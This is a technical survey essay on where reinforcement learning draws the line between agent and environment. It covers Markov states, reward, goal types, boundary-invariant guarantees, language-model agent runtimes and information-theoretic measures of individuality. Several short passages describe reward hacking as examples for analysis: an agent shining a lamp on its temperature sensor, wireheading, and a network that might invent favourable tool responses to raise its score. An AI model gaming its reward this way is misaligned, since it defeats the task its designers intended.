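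They also trained agents to find a goal on a 13×13 grid. When the shortest path was marked on the ground, a simple learner with 16 weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights did without the path. This is weaker evidence about memory than the theorem, because the path was not the agent's own trail. The path also showed the agent where to go, which no record of its past could have done at the start.

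### A part of a Markov world

A part of a Markov system usually isn't Markov by itself. In the Game of Life, the pattern on the whole grid determines the next pattern, but the state of a single cell does not determine its own next state. The cell's past helps predict that state only when the neighbours' states are unknown, because it carries information about them. If a live cell has been alternating between live and dead for a hundred steps, it is probably at the end of a row of three that keeps turning into a column, and is about to die. If it has been live throughout, it probably belongs to a pattern that doesn't change, and will stay live.

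The environment that an agent models is nearly always part of a larger system. Its state might include the air in the room but leave out the radiator, the weather and the neighbours' heating. Even if all of these obey memoryless laws, the next air temperature will still seem to depend on past temperatures as well as the current one.

### Other agents that learn

Other agents are especially awkward to leave out, because they change their behaviour as they learn. The fan heater from earlier warms a cold room within ten minutes with probability 0.8. Suppose this falls to 0.2 when a colleague opens the window. If the colleague opens it one time in ten when the room is cold, the heater works with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the colleague comes to like fresh air and opens it half the time, that falls to 0.5. If the thermostat's model has no variable for the colleague, the heater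 will seem to have become weaker, though neither the heater nor the physics of the room has changed.

Malenfant (2026) studies the general case in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*. Several agents act at once in a game with fixed rules, and the next state depends on the present state and all their actions. Suppose the other agents' policies depend only on the present state and stay fixed during each episode. Malenfant proves that averaging over their actions, as in the window example, then gives an MDP that exactly matches what the remaining agent experiences, whatever policy that agent follows. When the others learn between episodes, the agent faces a different MDP each time, even though the game is the same.

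The changes are no larger than the changes in the other agents' policies. In the example, the colleague's chance of opening the window rose by 0.4 and the heater's chance of success fell by 0.24. Malenfant also considers patterns of steps that appear in most of an agent's successful attempts, such as fetching a key before going to a door. If a pattern starts out common enough, it is guaranteed to stay common for a number of episodes inversely proportional to the other agents' learning rate, so halving that rate doubles the number of episodes.

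If the boundary is the line between the agent and everything else, learning by the other agents doesn't move it, contrary to Malenfant's description. Their learning changes the rule by which the environment responds. The changing rule can still satisfy the Markov property, since the next state may depend only on the present state and action at every step. We could even recover a single unchanging rule by adding the colleague's current policy to the state. But the thermostat can't observe that policy, and if the colleague also remembers or learns things during an episode, the state has to include those too.

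### Doing without the Markov assumption

Some researchers conclude that we should stop requiring a Markov state. Dong and colleagues consider agents much simpler than their environments, such as one that uses the web through a keyboard and screen. They let the environment be any function of the history, and the only state they use is the agent's. This state doesn't have to be Markov, and a fixed rule updates it from the present state, the agent's action and the new observation. The agent keeps a table of estimated values for each state and action, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and picks the action with the highest total.

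An agent can often act well with a state that is a poor predictor. Suppose it scores 1 point for correctly guessing the next symbol of the even process and 0 for a wrong guess. Without any memory, it can guess "1" every time and be right 2/3 of the time. Tracking the hidden state would not help, because "1" is always right in the odd state and both guesses are equally likely to be right in the even state. But suppose that a wrong guess loses 2 points and the agent may also pass. An agent that knows the hidden state guesses only in the odd state and averages 1/3 of a point per symbol, while one that remembers only the last symbol averages at most 1/6.

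Dong and colleagues measure the harm by the *distortion*, the largest difference in an action's true value between two histories that the agent treats as the same state. They prove that the agent's average reward eventually falls short of the best possible by no more than four times the distortion. The time this takes depends on the number of states the agent uses, not on the size of the environment. In some environments, even the best policy that uses those states falls short by at least the distortion, so the bound can't be improved by more than a factor of four.

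One example is a simulated service station where each customer pays $1. Fast service always takes one step and costs 50 cents. Slow service costs nothing but has a 1/2 probability of finishing at each step. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present, but the arrival of new customers depends on the longest of the last twelve service times. The state is therefore not Markov, but the agent gradually learned that fast service brings in more customers. Two simpler learners used slow service throughout.

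Giving up the Markov assumption here means that the agent may never find the best policy, and a designer who doesn't know the environment can't normally calculate the distortion. Learning is also slower. Even with zero distortion, the bound on the total reward lost over T steps grows roughly as T^(4/5), compared with T^(1/2) for agents in MDPs that restart at regular intervals. The guarantee also requires that the best policy available to the agent would earn the same long-run average reward after any history, which fails if, for example, a falling anvil can destroy the agent.

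Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reject the Markov property and two other assumptions common in work on MDPs: that the agent can return to earlier states or start again, and that learning is over once it has found the best policy. They argue that these two assumptions don't suit an agent that has to keep learning, and that moving to POMDPs doesn't help if one keeps them. They remark that you can never go back to the state you were in before reading their words. Their model keeps only the interface between agent and environment and an arbitrary function from histories to observations. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, adopts the same model and uses "state" to mean the agent's compression of its history.

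Without restarts, an agent's expected reward can't be measured by repeating a test. Bowling and Elelimy propose to judge agents by *hindsight rationality* instead. At each history the agent actually reached, its regret is the reward it could have expected from there after some systematic change to its policy, such as switching to one fixed policy, minus the reward it could expect without the change. The agent is hindsight rational if its average regret shrinks to zero for every change on a chosen list.

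They concede that this standard can't rank two agents, because each agent is judged on a history that its own actions produced. The standard also doesn't penalize mistakes that can't be undone. If an agent locks itself in a room where every action earns nothing, it has no better option from then on, so its average regret goes to zero, just as it does for an agent that stayed outside and learned well. This problem doesn't arise in MDPs where the agent can always return to earlier states, but only because those MDPs exclude rooms it can't leave.

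## Does it matter where reinforcement learning draws the line?

The standard rule in reinforcement learning, given by Sutton and Barto in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. The boundary therefore marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. For example, a Rubik's cube is part of the environment even if the agent knows exactly how it works, and the agent may still be unable to solve it.

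This rule puts the boundary well inside the body. A person's muscles, bones and sense organs are part of the environment, as are a robot's motors, joints and cameras. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans, and the agent is only the part that decides whether to search, wait or recharge. The charge level of the robot's battery is a state of the environment. In the thermostat, only the switch is part of the agent, because it can't set the sensor's reading or the heater's output at will.

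One machine can also contain several agents. If one part of a robot makes high-level decisions and another carries them out, the high-level agent's decisions are part of the state the low-level agent faces.

The rule doesn't settle the question about driving. A driver lacks absolute control over the torque on the tyres, because the engine can stall. But the driver's control over their own body isn't absolute either, because a foot can slip off a pedal and a muscle can cramp. Applied strictly, the rule pushes the boundary inwards until only the choice is left inside the agent. Sutton and Barto say that, in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards for a particular task fixes the boundary. The modeller can then use the rule to check those selections. A modeller who makes tyre torque the action has to assume that the agent always gets the torque it selects, which is reasonable unless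 the engine is failing.

### Why the reward comes from outside

Sutton and Barto accept that an animal or robot presumably computes its rewards inside its own body. They still treat that computation as part of the environment, because the reward defines the task. A thermostat that gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F has to heat a cold room to get it. If the thermostat could set the reward itself, it could get full reward in a freezing room, and the reward would no longer define a task.

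The model assumes that the agent can't set its reward at will, but this assumption doesn't protect any real reward mechanism. Suppose an agent is meant to heat a room, its reward depends on a temperature sensor, and it controls a lamp that can warm the sensor directly. The agent still can't set its reward at will, so the assumption holds. But "lamp shining on the sensor" is now a state with a high reward, and the best policy may be to leave the room cold, so the formal task is no longer the one the designer intended.

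Using a reward at all also limits which goals an agent can have. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a reward that depends only on the present state and action can capture a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that any two outcomes be comparable, so someone who thinks that happiness and justice have no common measure can't express that view as a reward.

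### What a goal can be about

Once there is a boundary, a goal can concern things on either side of it or the signals that cross it. Xu and Hubinger work this out in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*. They take a POMDP, remove the reward, and add internal states for the agent. Four steps then make up each round:

- The environment's state produces an observation.
- The observation changes the agent's internal state.
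- The internal state produces an action.
- The action changes the environment's state.

This gives four kinds of thing for a goal to be about.

| The goal concerns | Xu and Hubinger's example | Thermostat version |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | Making as many paperclips as possible | A room at 70°F |
| Observations | Living in a perfect virtual reality | A sensor reading of 70°F |
| Internal states | Inner peace | A stored value of "warm enough" |
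| Actions | Twitching | Closing the heater's circuit |

Xu and Hubinger think it is a stretch to say that a real thermostat's goal concerns the environment, since it responds only to the temperature right next to its sensor. In a simple thermostat, each reading also produces exactly one internal state, so they find it equally natural to say that its goal concerns its observations or its internal states.

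The classification depends on where the boundary is. If the sensor moves inside, its reading becomes an internal state, and a goal about observations becomes a goal about internal states, although nothing in the room has changed. Moving the boundary also affects what counts as "wireheading", which means satisfying a goal by a short circuit, such as putting wires in one's own brain. An agent that values certain internal states might do that, while one that values certain observations would build a virtual reality. Xu and Hubinger also consider an agent that only wants to twitch. Neither calling this wireheading nor denying it seems reasonable to them, and they suspect that the concept is confused.

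An agent's behaviour seldom reveals whether it cares about the world or only about its own observations. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation. She may care about the real world, or she may care only about her observations and intensely dislike the observation of entering a simulator. The second explanation is more complicated, but it fits everything she does. Some very simple worlds are exceptions. If the environment is a single switch, an agent that keeps flipping it can't have a preference that depends only on the switch's position, because it would stop at the position it preferred.

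### One program with two guarantees

A boundary can also run through software that a designer controls completely. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn to play Atari video games. The screen has more pixels than a program needs, so a preprocessing step shrinks the image before passing it to a neural network. Without changing the code, one can treat this step as the environment's last or the agent's first.

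Moving the line changes the quantity that the program is supposed to learn. The optimal value function, Q*(s, a), gives the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. If shrinking the screen image is part of the agent, each full-size screen is a state with its own values. If it is part of the environment, the agent's history contains only small images. Two screens that differ in a small detail may then be indistinguishable, and Q* gives them a single value averaged over both.

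Moving the boundary does not affect the learning algorithm. The algorithm has a set of candidate functions, and it uses states and actions only to calculate what each candidate predicts for the recorded data. These predictions are the same wherever the boundary is. But theorems about the algorithm often assume that one of the candidates equals Q*, which can be true under one boundary and false under another.

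Jiang demonstrates this with a contextual bandit, a task that lasts a single step: the agent sees a context, takes an action and receives a reward. The two contexts are equally likely, and only one action is available. Its reward is 1 in one context and 0 in the other. The algorithm has only one candidate function, which predicts a reward of 0.5 in both. For example, suppose the contexts are a red lamp and a green lamp, and the preprocessing step is a filter that removes colour.

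If the filter belongs to the agent, the environment shows either a red lamp that always gives a reward of 1 or a green lamp that always gives 0. The candidate's prediction is wrong by 0.5 each time. If the filter belongs to the environment, it shows only a grey lamp that gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the candidate's prediction is exactly right.

A standard theorem gives a lower limit on the average reward v of the policy that the algorithm learns:

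v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v* is the best possible average reward, 0.5 in this example. C measures how thoroughly the data cover the available actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data, and we can take it to be 0. The last term, ε_approx, is the mean squared difference between Q* and the closest candidate.

- With the filter in the environment, ε_approx is 0, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5.
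- With the filter in the agent, ε_approx is ½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.5² = 0.25, so the theorem guarantees at least 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

Both statements are true, since the program earns 0.5 on average whatever happens. But a guarantee of −0.5 is useless in a task whose rewards are never negative. Someone who relied on the theorem would trust or distrust the same program depending on how they described the filter.

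### A guarantee that ignores the boundary

Jiang's solution is to make assumptions only about quantities that stay the same when the boundary moves. These are the candidates' predictions and their plain averages over data that the agent could naturally encounter. A candidate function no longer has to be right about every state. Jiang calls a candidate f* *valid* for a bandit if it meets two conditions:

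- Its average prediction equals the average reward whenever the agent follows the policy of any candidate, which means choosing the actions that the candidate rates highest.
- On the training data, every other candidate's mean squared error exceeds that of f* by exactly the mean squared difference between the two functions.

Under the new theorem, v ≥ v(f*) − 2√(Cε), where v(f*) is the average reward from following f*. In the lamp example, the candidate predicts 0.5, which matches the average reward, so it is valid whichever side of the filter the boundary is on, and the guarantee is 0.5 in both cases.

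The second condition is needed because a function that is right on average can have a larger squared error than one that is wrong on average. Suppose the reward is exactly 0.5 for both lamps. A function that predicts 1 for red and 0 for green is right on average, but its mean squared error is 0.25. One that predicts 0.6 for both is too high by 0.1 on average, but its mean squared error is only 0.01, so an algorithm that minimises squared error picks it.

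Jiang also extends the analysis to tasks with many steps, with an algorithm called fitted Q-iteration. In each round, the algorithm fits a new function to the reward plus the discounted value that the previous function gives to the best next action. The guarantee requires a valid candidate for every round, whichever function the round starts from.

Checking these assumptions for every candidate and every kind of data would take a lot of work, and Jiang admits that the general test for whether an analysis doesn't depend on the boundary isn't fully rigorous. Ordinary analyses make stronger assumptions but are mathematically easier, and Jiang doesn't suggest giving them up.

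The new guarantee also measures an agent against a lower standard. Suppose the task changes so that the agent earns 1 for naming the lamp's colour correctly and 0 otherwise. An agent that can see colour earns 1 every time, while one behind the filter can average at most 0.5. Jiang's theorem compares the second agent only with what its own candidates could achieve, so an average of 0.5 counts as perfect. This is a fair test of the learning algorithm, but it won't help a designer decide whether to remove the filter.

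### Who can see the coin?

The colour-naming task shows that the best possible reward also depends on the boundary. A fixed policy's average reward from the usual starting conditions is the same wherever the boundary is drawn, because anyone can measure it by running the policy many times.

The boundary even determines whether an environment is random. A computer game gets its dice rolls from a pseudorandom number generator, which computes each roll from a number stored in memory. If the game's state includes that number, the state and the player's action fully determine what happens next. Jiang calls this extreme choice "boundary 0". Its optimal policy is the one a player would follow if they knew every future roll. One can treat any environment as deterministic in the same way by imagining that all its random outcomes are fixed at the start but hidden.

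Data from ordinary play may not show which description is right. If no situation ever recurs exactly, a lamp that gives reward at random produces the same kind of record as a lamp whose reward depends on some hidden detail. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to restore an earlier situation and try again. Restoring the screen is a different experiment from restoring the computer's whole memory, and choosing between them already means choosing a boundary.

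These differences cause practical trouble when one agent learns from another. Suppose a game ends with a bet on a hidden coin, and earlier moves can load the coin towards heads. A player who can't see the coin should load it and then bet on heads. A player who can see it always wins whatever its earlier moves, so it has no reason to load the coin. Recordings of its games are therefore useless to the other player. Jiang constructs a task with this structure and points out that the mismatch can arise in practice, because networks sometimes learn to play Atari games by imitating planning programs that copy the game's entire memory. Describing the task differently can't fix this, because the two players actually receive different information.

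### Memory on the floor

An agent can sometimes store less information inside its boundary if more is available outside. Martin and colleagues proved that an artifact, such as a folded page, makes an earlier observation unnecessary for predicting the next one. Their proof splits the information in a history into what the rest of the history contains and what the earlier observation adds. If the artifact determines the earlier observation, that observation adds nothing. But the artifact must determine both that the observation occurred and when. A fold shows that the reader has seen the page unfolded, but not on which day.

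In their grid experiments, an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal, then returns to the start. It can't see its own position, but each cell has its own faint pattern of black pixels. The simpler of two designs estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels, with one weight per pixel. The researchers varied the number of weights and ran each setting thirty times. The table gives the average total reward with no visible path, with the shortest path marked on the floor, and with a fading trail left by the agent.

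| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Agent's own trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights and the marked path earned more than three times as much as one with 64 weights and no marked path, so Martin and colleagues conclude that the small agent is using the floor as memory. But an agent with 16 weights also sees only the central 16 pixels of its view, so the experiment reduces its vision along with its memory. Martin and colleagues treat the cropping as part of the environment. As with Jiang's filter, one could equally well treat it as part of the agent, and the limit on vision would then belong to the agent.

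The agent's own trail is the closest thing here to real memory, because the agent both writes and reads it, but it helped much less. The only statistically significant saving was that 256 weights with the trail beat 400 without it, but without a path, 400 weights had already done slightly worse than 256. The second design, a small neural network, couldn't learn with the fading trail, so the researchers left it out of that test. With a fixed path that led towards the goal and then veered away, the network showed no significant saving at any size. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a helpful sign can replace some of an agent's capacity, but weak evidence that an agent's own traces can.

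By Sutton and Barto's rule, the trail belongs to the environment, since it fades whatever the agent does. Applied as strictly, the rule would also exclude the agent's weights, because the agent can't set those at will either. (Defenders of the "extended mind" would draw the boundary around both.)

### Boundaries that move as control grows

Part of the difficulty may be that reinforcement learning has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. Harutyunyan made this point in 2020, and Abel and colleagues take it up in *Three Dogmas*. They argue that a particular learning algorithm is one way an agent might work, not a general account of what an agent is. They say the lack of such an account makes some questions hard to study, including where the boundary lies.

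Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. The fan heater, for example, warms a cold room within ten minutes with probability 0.8. At first, the agent can only switch it on and observe what happens. But half an hour of heating warms the room with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. Once the agent has learned this, it can plan as though "make the room warm" were a single action.

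Control can also shrink. If someone leaves the window open and the chance of success in each ten-minute period falls to 0.2, half an hour of heating warms the room with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The agent can no longer warm the room simply by deciding to. It never had the absolute control that Sutton and Barto's rule requires, but before the window was left open, its failures were rare enough to ignore.

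In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue that the Markov assumption builds in a clean boundary between agent and environment. An agent that receives a Markov state already has all the information it needs, so it never has to rearrange its surroundings to get it. People do this constantly, for example when they tidy a desk before working, and even expert Tetris players rotate a falling piece on the screen instead of in their heads. Harutyunyan and colleagues believe that maximising reward can't explain such behaviour on its own, and that agents also need a drive towards a good fit with their environment.

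This seems too strong. A modeller can include the state of the desk in an MDP and reward only the finished work, and the best policy may still begin with tidying. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that tidying should eventually increase reward. They object that an agent will struggle to discover this, because the reward comes much later and standard methods treat missing information as noise. That is a good reason to look for better learning methods, but it doesn't show that agents need a second goal.

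### An agent built around a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called its context, and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. To make an agent, engineers surround the model with ordinary software. For example, if the model writes a request to search the web, the software runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a split between a learned core and an engineered "runtime". The runtime determines which tools are available, what format a request must have, what to keep in memory, how often to retry after a failure and when to stop.

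There are at least three places to draw the boundary of such an agent.

| Inside the boundary | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The whole context | The next piece of text |
| Weights and context | Text that the runtime adds | Complete messages and tool requests |
| Weights, context and runtime | Web pages, files and users' messages | Searches, edits and messages that the runtime carries out |

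If the boundary is drawn around the weights, the agent has no memory of its current task. The context is outside the agent, which rereads all of it at every step, including its own earlier words. This is an extreme version of the agent on the marked floor. Strictly speaking, the agent doesn't choose the next word either, because the model only outputs probabilities and the software around it draws a word at random from them.

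Including the context in the agent gives it a memory that it doesn't fully control. In a long task, the runtime may cut or summarise the context to make room. If the runtime is part of the environment, the environment has then changed the agent's internal state without sending it an observation, which can't happen to a Cartesian agent. If the runtime is also part of the agent, the agent has changed its own memory. If the agent is only the weights, the shortened context is a new observation.

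The boundary also determines whether a mistake is attributed to the agent or to its environment. Suppose a model requests a train timetable, the timetable service fails, and the runtime retries three times before reporting "no trains found". If the runtime is part of the environment, the agent made one request and received a false observation, whereas if the runtime is part of the agent, the agent tried four times and misread the result. The thermostat with the faulty sensor raised the same question, but here the answer affects how people describe a model's abilities. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on the format of its prompts and memory and the rules for retrying and stopping. A model run under two such setups is one agent in two environments if the boundary is drawn around the weights. If the boundary includes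 the runtime, there are two agents, and a test of one may not predict how the other behaves.

The paper attributes this sensitivity to the narrow channel between the two parts. What the runtime stores can affect the model only after the runtime writes it out as text. By Haugeland's standard, such a narrow channel is a good place for an interface. It also appears to pass Clark's test, since engineers can connect a different model to the same runtime. But if a small change of format alters what the whole system does, the parts are less separable than the ability to swap models suggests, as with the evolved oscillators whose frequency changed when the researchers replaced their transistors.

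Functions can also move across this boundary while the channel stays the same. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how reinforcement learning on long tasks can teach a model which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from an error. Engineers previously had to write rules for these decisions in the runtime. After training, the runtime may still receive tool requests in the same format, but more of the policy is in the model's weights.

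Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, go further and move part of the environment into the model. Training an agent to use tools normally requires a real or simulated service to answer its requests. In their method, one network plays both parts. With an instruction to act, it writes a tool request; with an instruction to rehearse, it writes the response that the tool might give. If h is the history so far, each round has the form

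a ~ π(· | h, act), then o ~ π(· | h, a, rehearse), then h becomes hao,

where "~" means that the network draws a request or response from its probabilities. A separate evaluator scores the finished attempt, and this score trains the network in both roles. The observations now come from inside the weights, while the reward still comes from outside, as Sutton and Barto's rule requires.

On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an 8-billion-parameter network averaged 36.7% after this training, compared with 31.2% after standard reinforcement learning. Using separate networks for acting and rehearsing gave an average of 35.5%, so sharing the weights accounts for only 1.2 of the 5.5 percentage points gained. Xu and colleagues did not test networks with more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

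The score for a finished attempt doesn't directly measure whether the invented responses were realistic. A network could in principle raise its score by inventing responses in which every search finds a cheap ticket. The better results on τ²-Bench, where the network no longer supplies the responses, suggest that this was not the main effect of training.

The standard loop needs one function for the agent and another for the environment. During this training, a single network computes both, so a boundary around the weights would enclose both. The instruction to act or to rehearse still separates them. The environment also changes whenever the agent learns, because each update alters the weights that produce the environment's responses.

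After training, the network can rehearse a task privately before attempting it. In a single run with more random sampling, two rehearsals raised its score on τ²-Bench from 31.4% to 38.0%. When the original, untrained network did the rehearsing, the score reached only 32.2%. Each rehearsal is a series of actions and observations if the boundary is around the weights, but it is thinking if the boundary is around the whole system, because nothing crosses that boundary until the runtime sends a real request.

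## Can information measures pick an agent out of raw dynamics?

Each boundary so far was drawn by a modeller who already had an agent in mind. Some researchers in artificial life and theoretical biology instead start with variables that change over time, label none of them as an agent, and look for a part that stands out by the information it keeps, receives or sends. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) imagine visitors to an exoplanet who could pick out its living individuals from a survey, knowing almost nothing beforehand about the form life takes there.

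### The loop as a causal graph

The usual starting point is a graph of what affects what. Every variable has one node for each time step, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. In the simplest version, which Krakauer and colleagues use, the world has two parts, a candidate system S and its environment E. Arrows run from both S and E to each of their next states, S′ and E′.

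Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv drew a fuller version, the *perception-action loop*, in which the environment affects a sensor, the sensor affects the agent's memory and action, and the action affects the environment's next state. Naftali Tishby and Polani later built on it.

In the simple graph, a system perceives nothing without an arrow from E to S′ and can't act without an arrow from S to E′. The pair (S, E) is a Markov state, but S alone usually isn't. Since S and E are only labels, one can divide the same variables in many ways and score each division.

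### Autonomy in one-bit systems

The scores use conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y adds, on average, to what Z already reveals about X. Everything that the present reveals about the system's next state then splits in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E).

Three of these terms serve as measures:

- A* = I(S′; S) is how well the system's present state predicts its next one.
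- nC = I(S′; E | S) is what the environment adds to that prediction. If it is zero, the system is *informationally closed*.
- A = I(S′; S | E) is what the system adds to a prediction from the environment alone.

In *Autonomy* (2008), Nils Bertschinger and colleagues propose a measure of autonomy, A, for systems that can't influence their environment. It uses the environment's whole history instead of its present state. For systems that fully control their environment, they propose A*.

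A stone is informationally closed because almost nothing reaches it, but a system could also be closed because its state already predicts how the environment will affect it. *Non-trivial informational closure*, or NTIC, is meant to pick out systems of the second kind. It equals I(S′; E) − nC, which by the equation above is the same as A* − A. Krakauer and colleagues note this equivalence in an earlier version of their paper, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014).

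Suppose S and E are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They are independent in the first three rows of this table and always equal in the last.

| Rule for the next state | A* | A | nC | I(S′; E) | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S′ = S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S′ = E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S′ = S XOR E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| S′ = S or S′ = E, with S = E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first rule describes a switch that nobody touches, and it receives the maximum autonomy score. The second describes a simple thermostat, if E records whether the room is cold and S records whether the heater's switch is closed. In a room that is cold or warm at random, the thermostat has no autonomy by either measure.

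XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The third rule describes a lamp with a push-button that turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. If someone presses the button half the time, knowing only whether they pressed it doesn't help you guess whether the lamp is now on, and neither does knowing only whether it was on before. Knowing both tells you whether it is on. There is only one bit to explain, but nC counts it as coming from the environment and A counts the same bit as coming from the system.

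In the last row, the data can't show which rule is at work. The two bits are always equal, so a system that remembers its own state goes through exactly the same states as one that copies its environment. *Autonomy* therefore offers a "causal" measure for cases where the researcher already knows how the parts interact. This measure separates remembering from copying, but the lamp remains a problem because neither its state nor the button causes the result alone.

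Krakauer and colleagues make these ambiguities explicit by dividing the information about S′ into four parts: one unique to S, one unique to E, one shared by both, and a *complementary* part that exists only in the combination of S and E. A* is the shared part plus the part unique to S, A is the complementary part plus the part unique to S, and nC is the complementary part plus the part unique to E. The lamp's one bit is all complementary, and the bit in the last row is all shared. Theorists still dispute how to calculate the four parts in general.

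Krakauer and colleagues call A* "organismal" individuality and A "colonial" individuality. These names are an interpretation added to the mathematics, and the interpretation was different in the 2014 version, where single organisms were supposed to have a high A and communities a high A* − A.

A* seems a doubtful sign of an organism. In simulations with two interacting bits, Krakauer and colleagues found that a system strongly coupled to a random environment had a high nC. When they gave the environment a memory, A* became high and nC low, which they describe as the system adapting to its environment. But a system can achieve this just by copying its environment. In their second setting, the environment keeps its state with a probability of about 0.98 at each step, and a bit that copies it has an A* of 0.87 and an nC of 0.13, although A is still zero.

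### Widening the boundary

The proposed method for finding an individual's boundary in the 2014 version of the theory is to add variables to S one at a time. A variable belongs to the individual if adding it raises autonomy; otherwise, S now extends past the boundary.

This works for the lamp if the button keeps its position from one step to the next. The lamp alone has an A* of 0 and an nC of 1. The lamp and button together have an A* of 2 bits, because the present state of the pair fixes its next state, and an nC of 0. So the procedure merges them.

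It would also merge unrelated things. Suppose S is a coin lying on a table, equally likely to show either face, and we add to S a second such coin on another continent. Each coin keeps its face, so A* rises from 1 bit to 2. According to the 2014 version, including a second animal's limbs should not improve our predictions of the first animal. That is probably true, but A* also counts how well the enlarged system predicts the limbs.

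In the 2020 version, Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that A* and A never fall as a system grows, so these measures can't locate exact boundaries. They suggest adding a penalty for size. It would have to be large enough to exclude the second coin but small enough to keep an animal's own limbs, and information theory doesn't determine its value. Informational closure doesn't determine where to stop widening the boundary either. It can rise or fall as the boundary widens, but the universe as a whole is always closed because nothing is outside it.

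*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the theory to groups of species. It counts a group as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and if adding anything would make the prediction worse. No group could meet the second condition if scored by A* itself, so a search of this kind needs a score that adjusts for size.

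### Influence in both directions

Other measures concern what crosses the interface. Klyubin and colleagues defined *empowerment* as the most information that an agent's actions could carry about what it observes afterwards. Over n steps it is

max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ),

where the maximum is over all probabilities that the agent could give to sequences of n actions.

In the earlier fan heater example, an agent in a cold room has a one-step empowerment of 0.62 bits if it observes the room's condition correctly. Opening the window cuts the heater's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, which lowers empowerment to 0.11 bits. Empowerment depends only on what the agent could do, so an agent that never uses the heater has just as much as one that does.

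Klyubin's version treats the actions as a sequence chosen in advance. A later version by Philippe Capdepuy lets the agent respond to what it observes, and replaces mutual information with *directed information*:

I(A → O) = the sum over i of I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the actions so far help predict the next observation, beyond what earlier observations reveal. Abel and colleagues generalise this to any stretch of time and use the same quantity in the opposite direction to define *plasticity*, the influence of observations on actions. An agent's plasticity is then identical to its environment's empowerment.

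Plasticity and empowerment limit each other because their sum is bounded. James and Peter Massey proved that the mutual information between two sequences equals the directed information one way plus the directed information the other way. With two possible actions and two possible observations, the action and observation sequences can share at most 100 bits over 100 rounds. If an agent chooses its actions by coin toss and each observation repeats the action, all 100 bits flow from agent to environment. If the observations are coin tosses and each action repeats the previous observation, 99 bits flow the other way, because the first action has nothing to repeat. No agent can reach both totals, since together they exceed 100 bits. Abel and colleagues extend the Masseys' law to their general measure and use it to prove that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension.

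"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" suggests that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This rules out stones, but it can't distinguish an agent from its surroundings. A thermostat's empowerment is its room's plasticity, and its plasticity is the room's empowerment, so if the thermostat passes the test, the room does too. This happens because the standard loop treats agent and environment symmetrically. Both measures also require an interface, so we can use them to compare boundaries only after someone has proposed them.

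### Information that helps a system last

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, break the symmetry by asking which information a system needs in order to go on existing. Their test compares two futures:

- In the first, the system and environment start from their actual joint distribution, p(x, y).
- In the second, they start from p(x)p(y). Each side has the same statistics as before, but the mutual information between them is gone.

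After a chosen time, the researcher compares the system's *viability* in the two cases. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly measure viability by negative entropy, so a system has high viability if its state stays within a small range of possibilities.

Swapping rocks between fields does not make them more likely to crumble within a year, so a rock gains almost nothing from its correlations with its surroundings. Birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die if someone moved them to random forests. This test therefore ranks the bird above the rock, a clear improvement over A*, which ranks the rock above almost everything.

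The test can also separate useful information from useless information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate an agent in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent starts out knowing where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can eat anything within one location of itself, so removing information about which of the three central locations contains the food doesn't reduce its viability. The agent still needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call these remaining 1.37 bits the *semantic information*.

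A second version of the measure scrambles information flow during the run instead of the correlations at the start. It suits cases such as a bacterium that keeps sensing a chemical gradient and swimming towards food.

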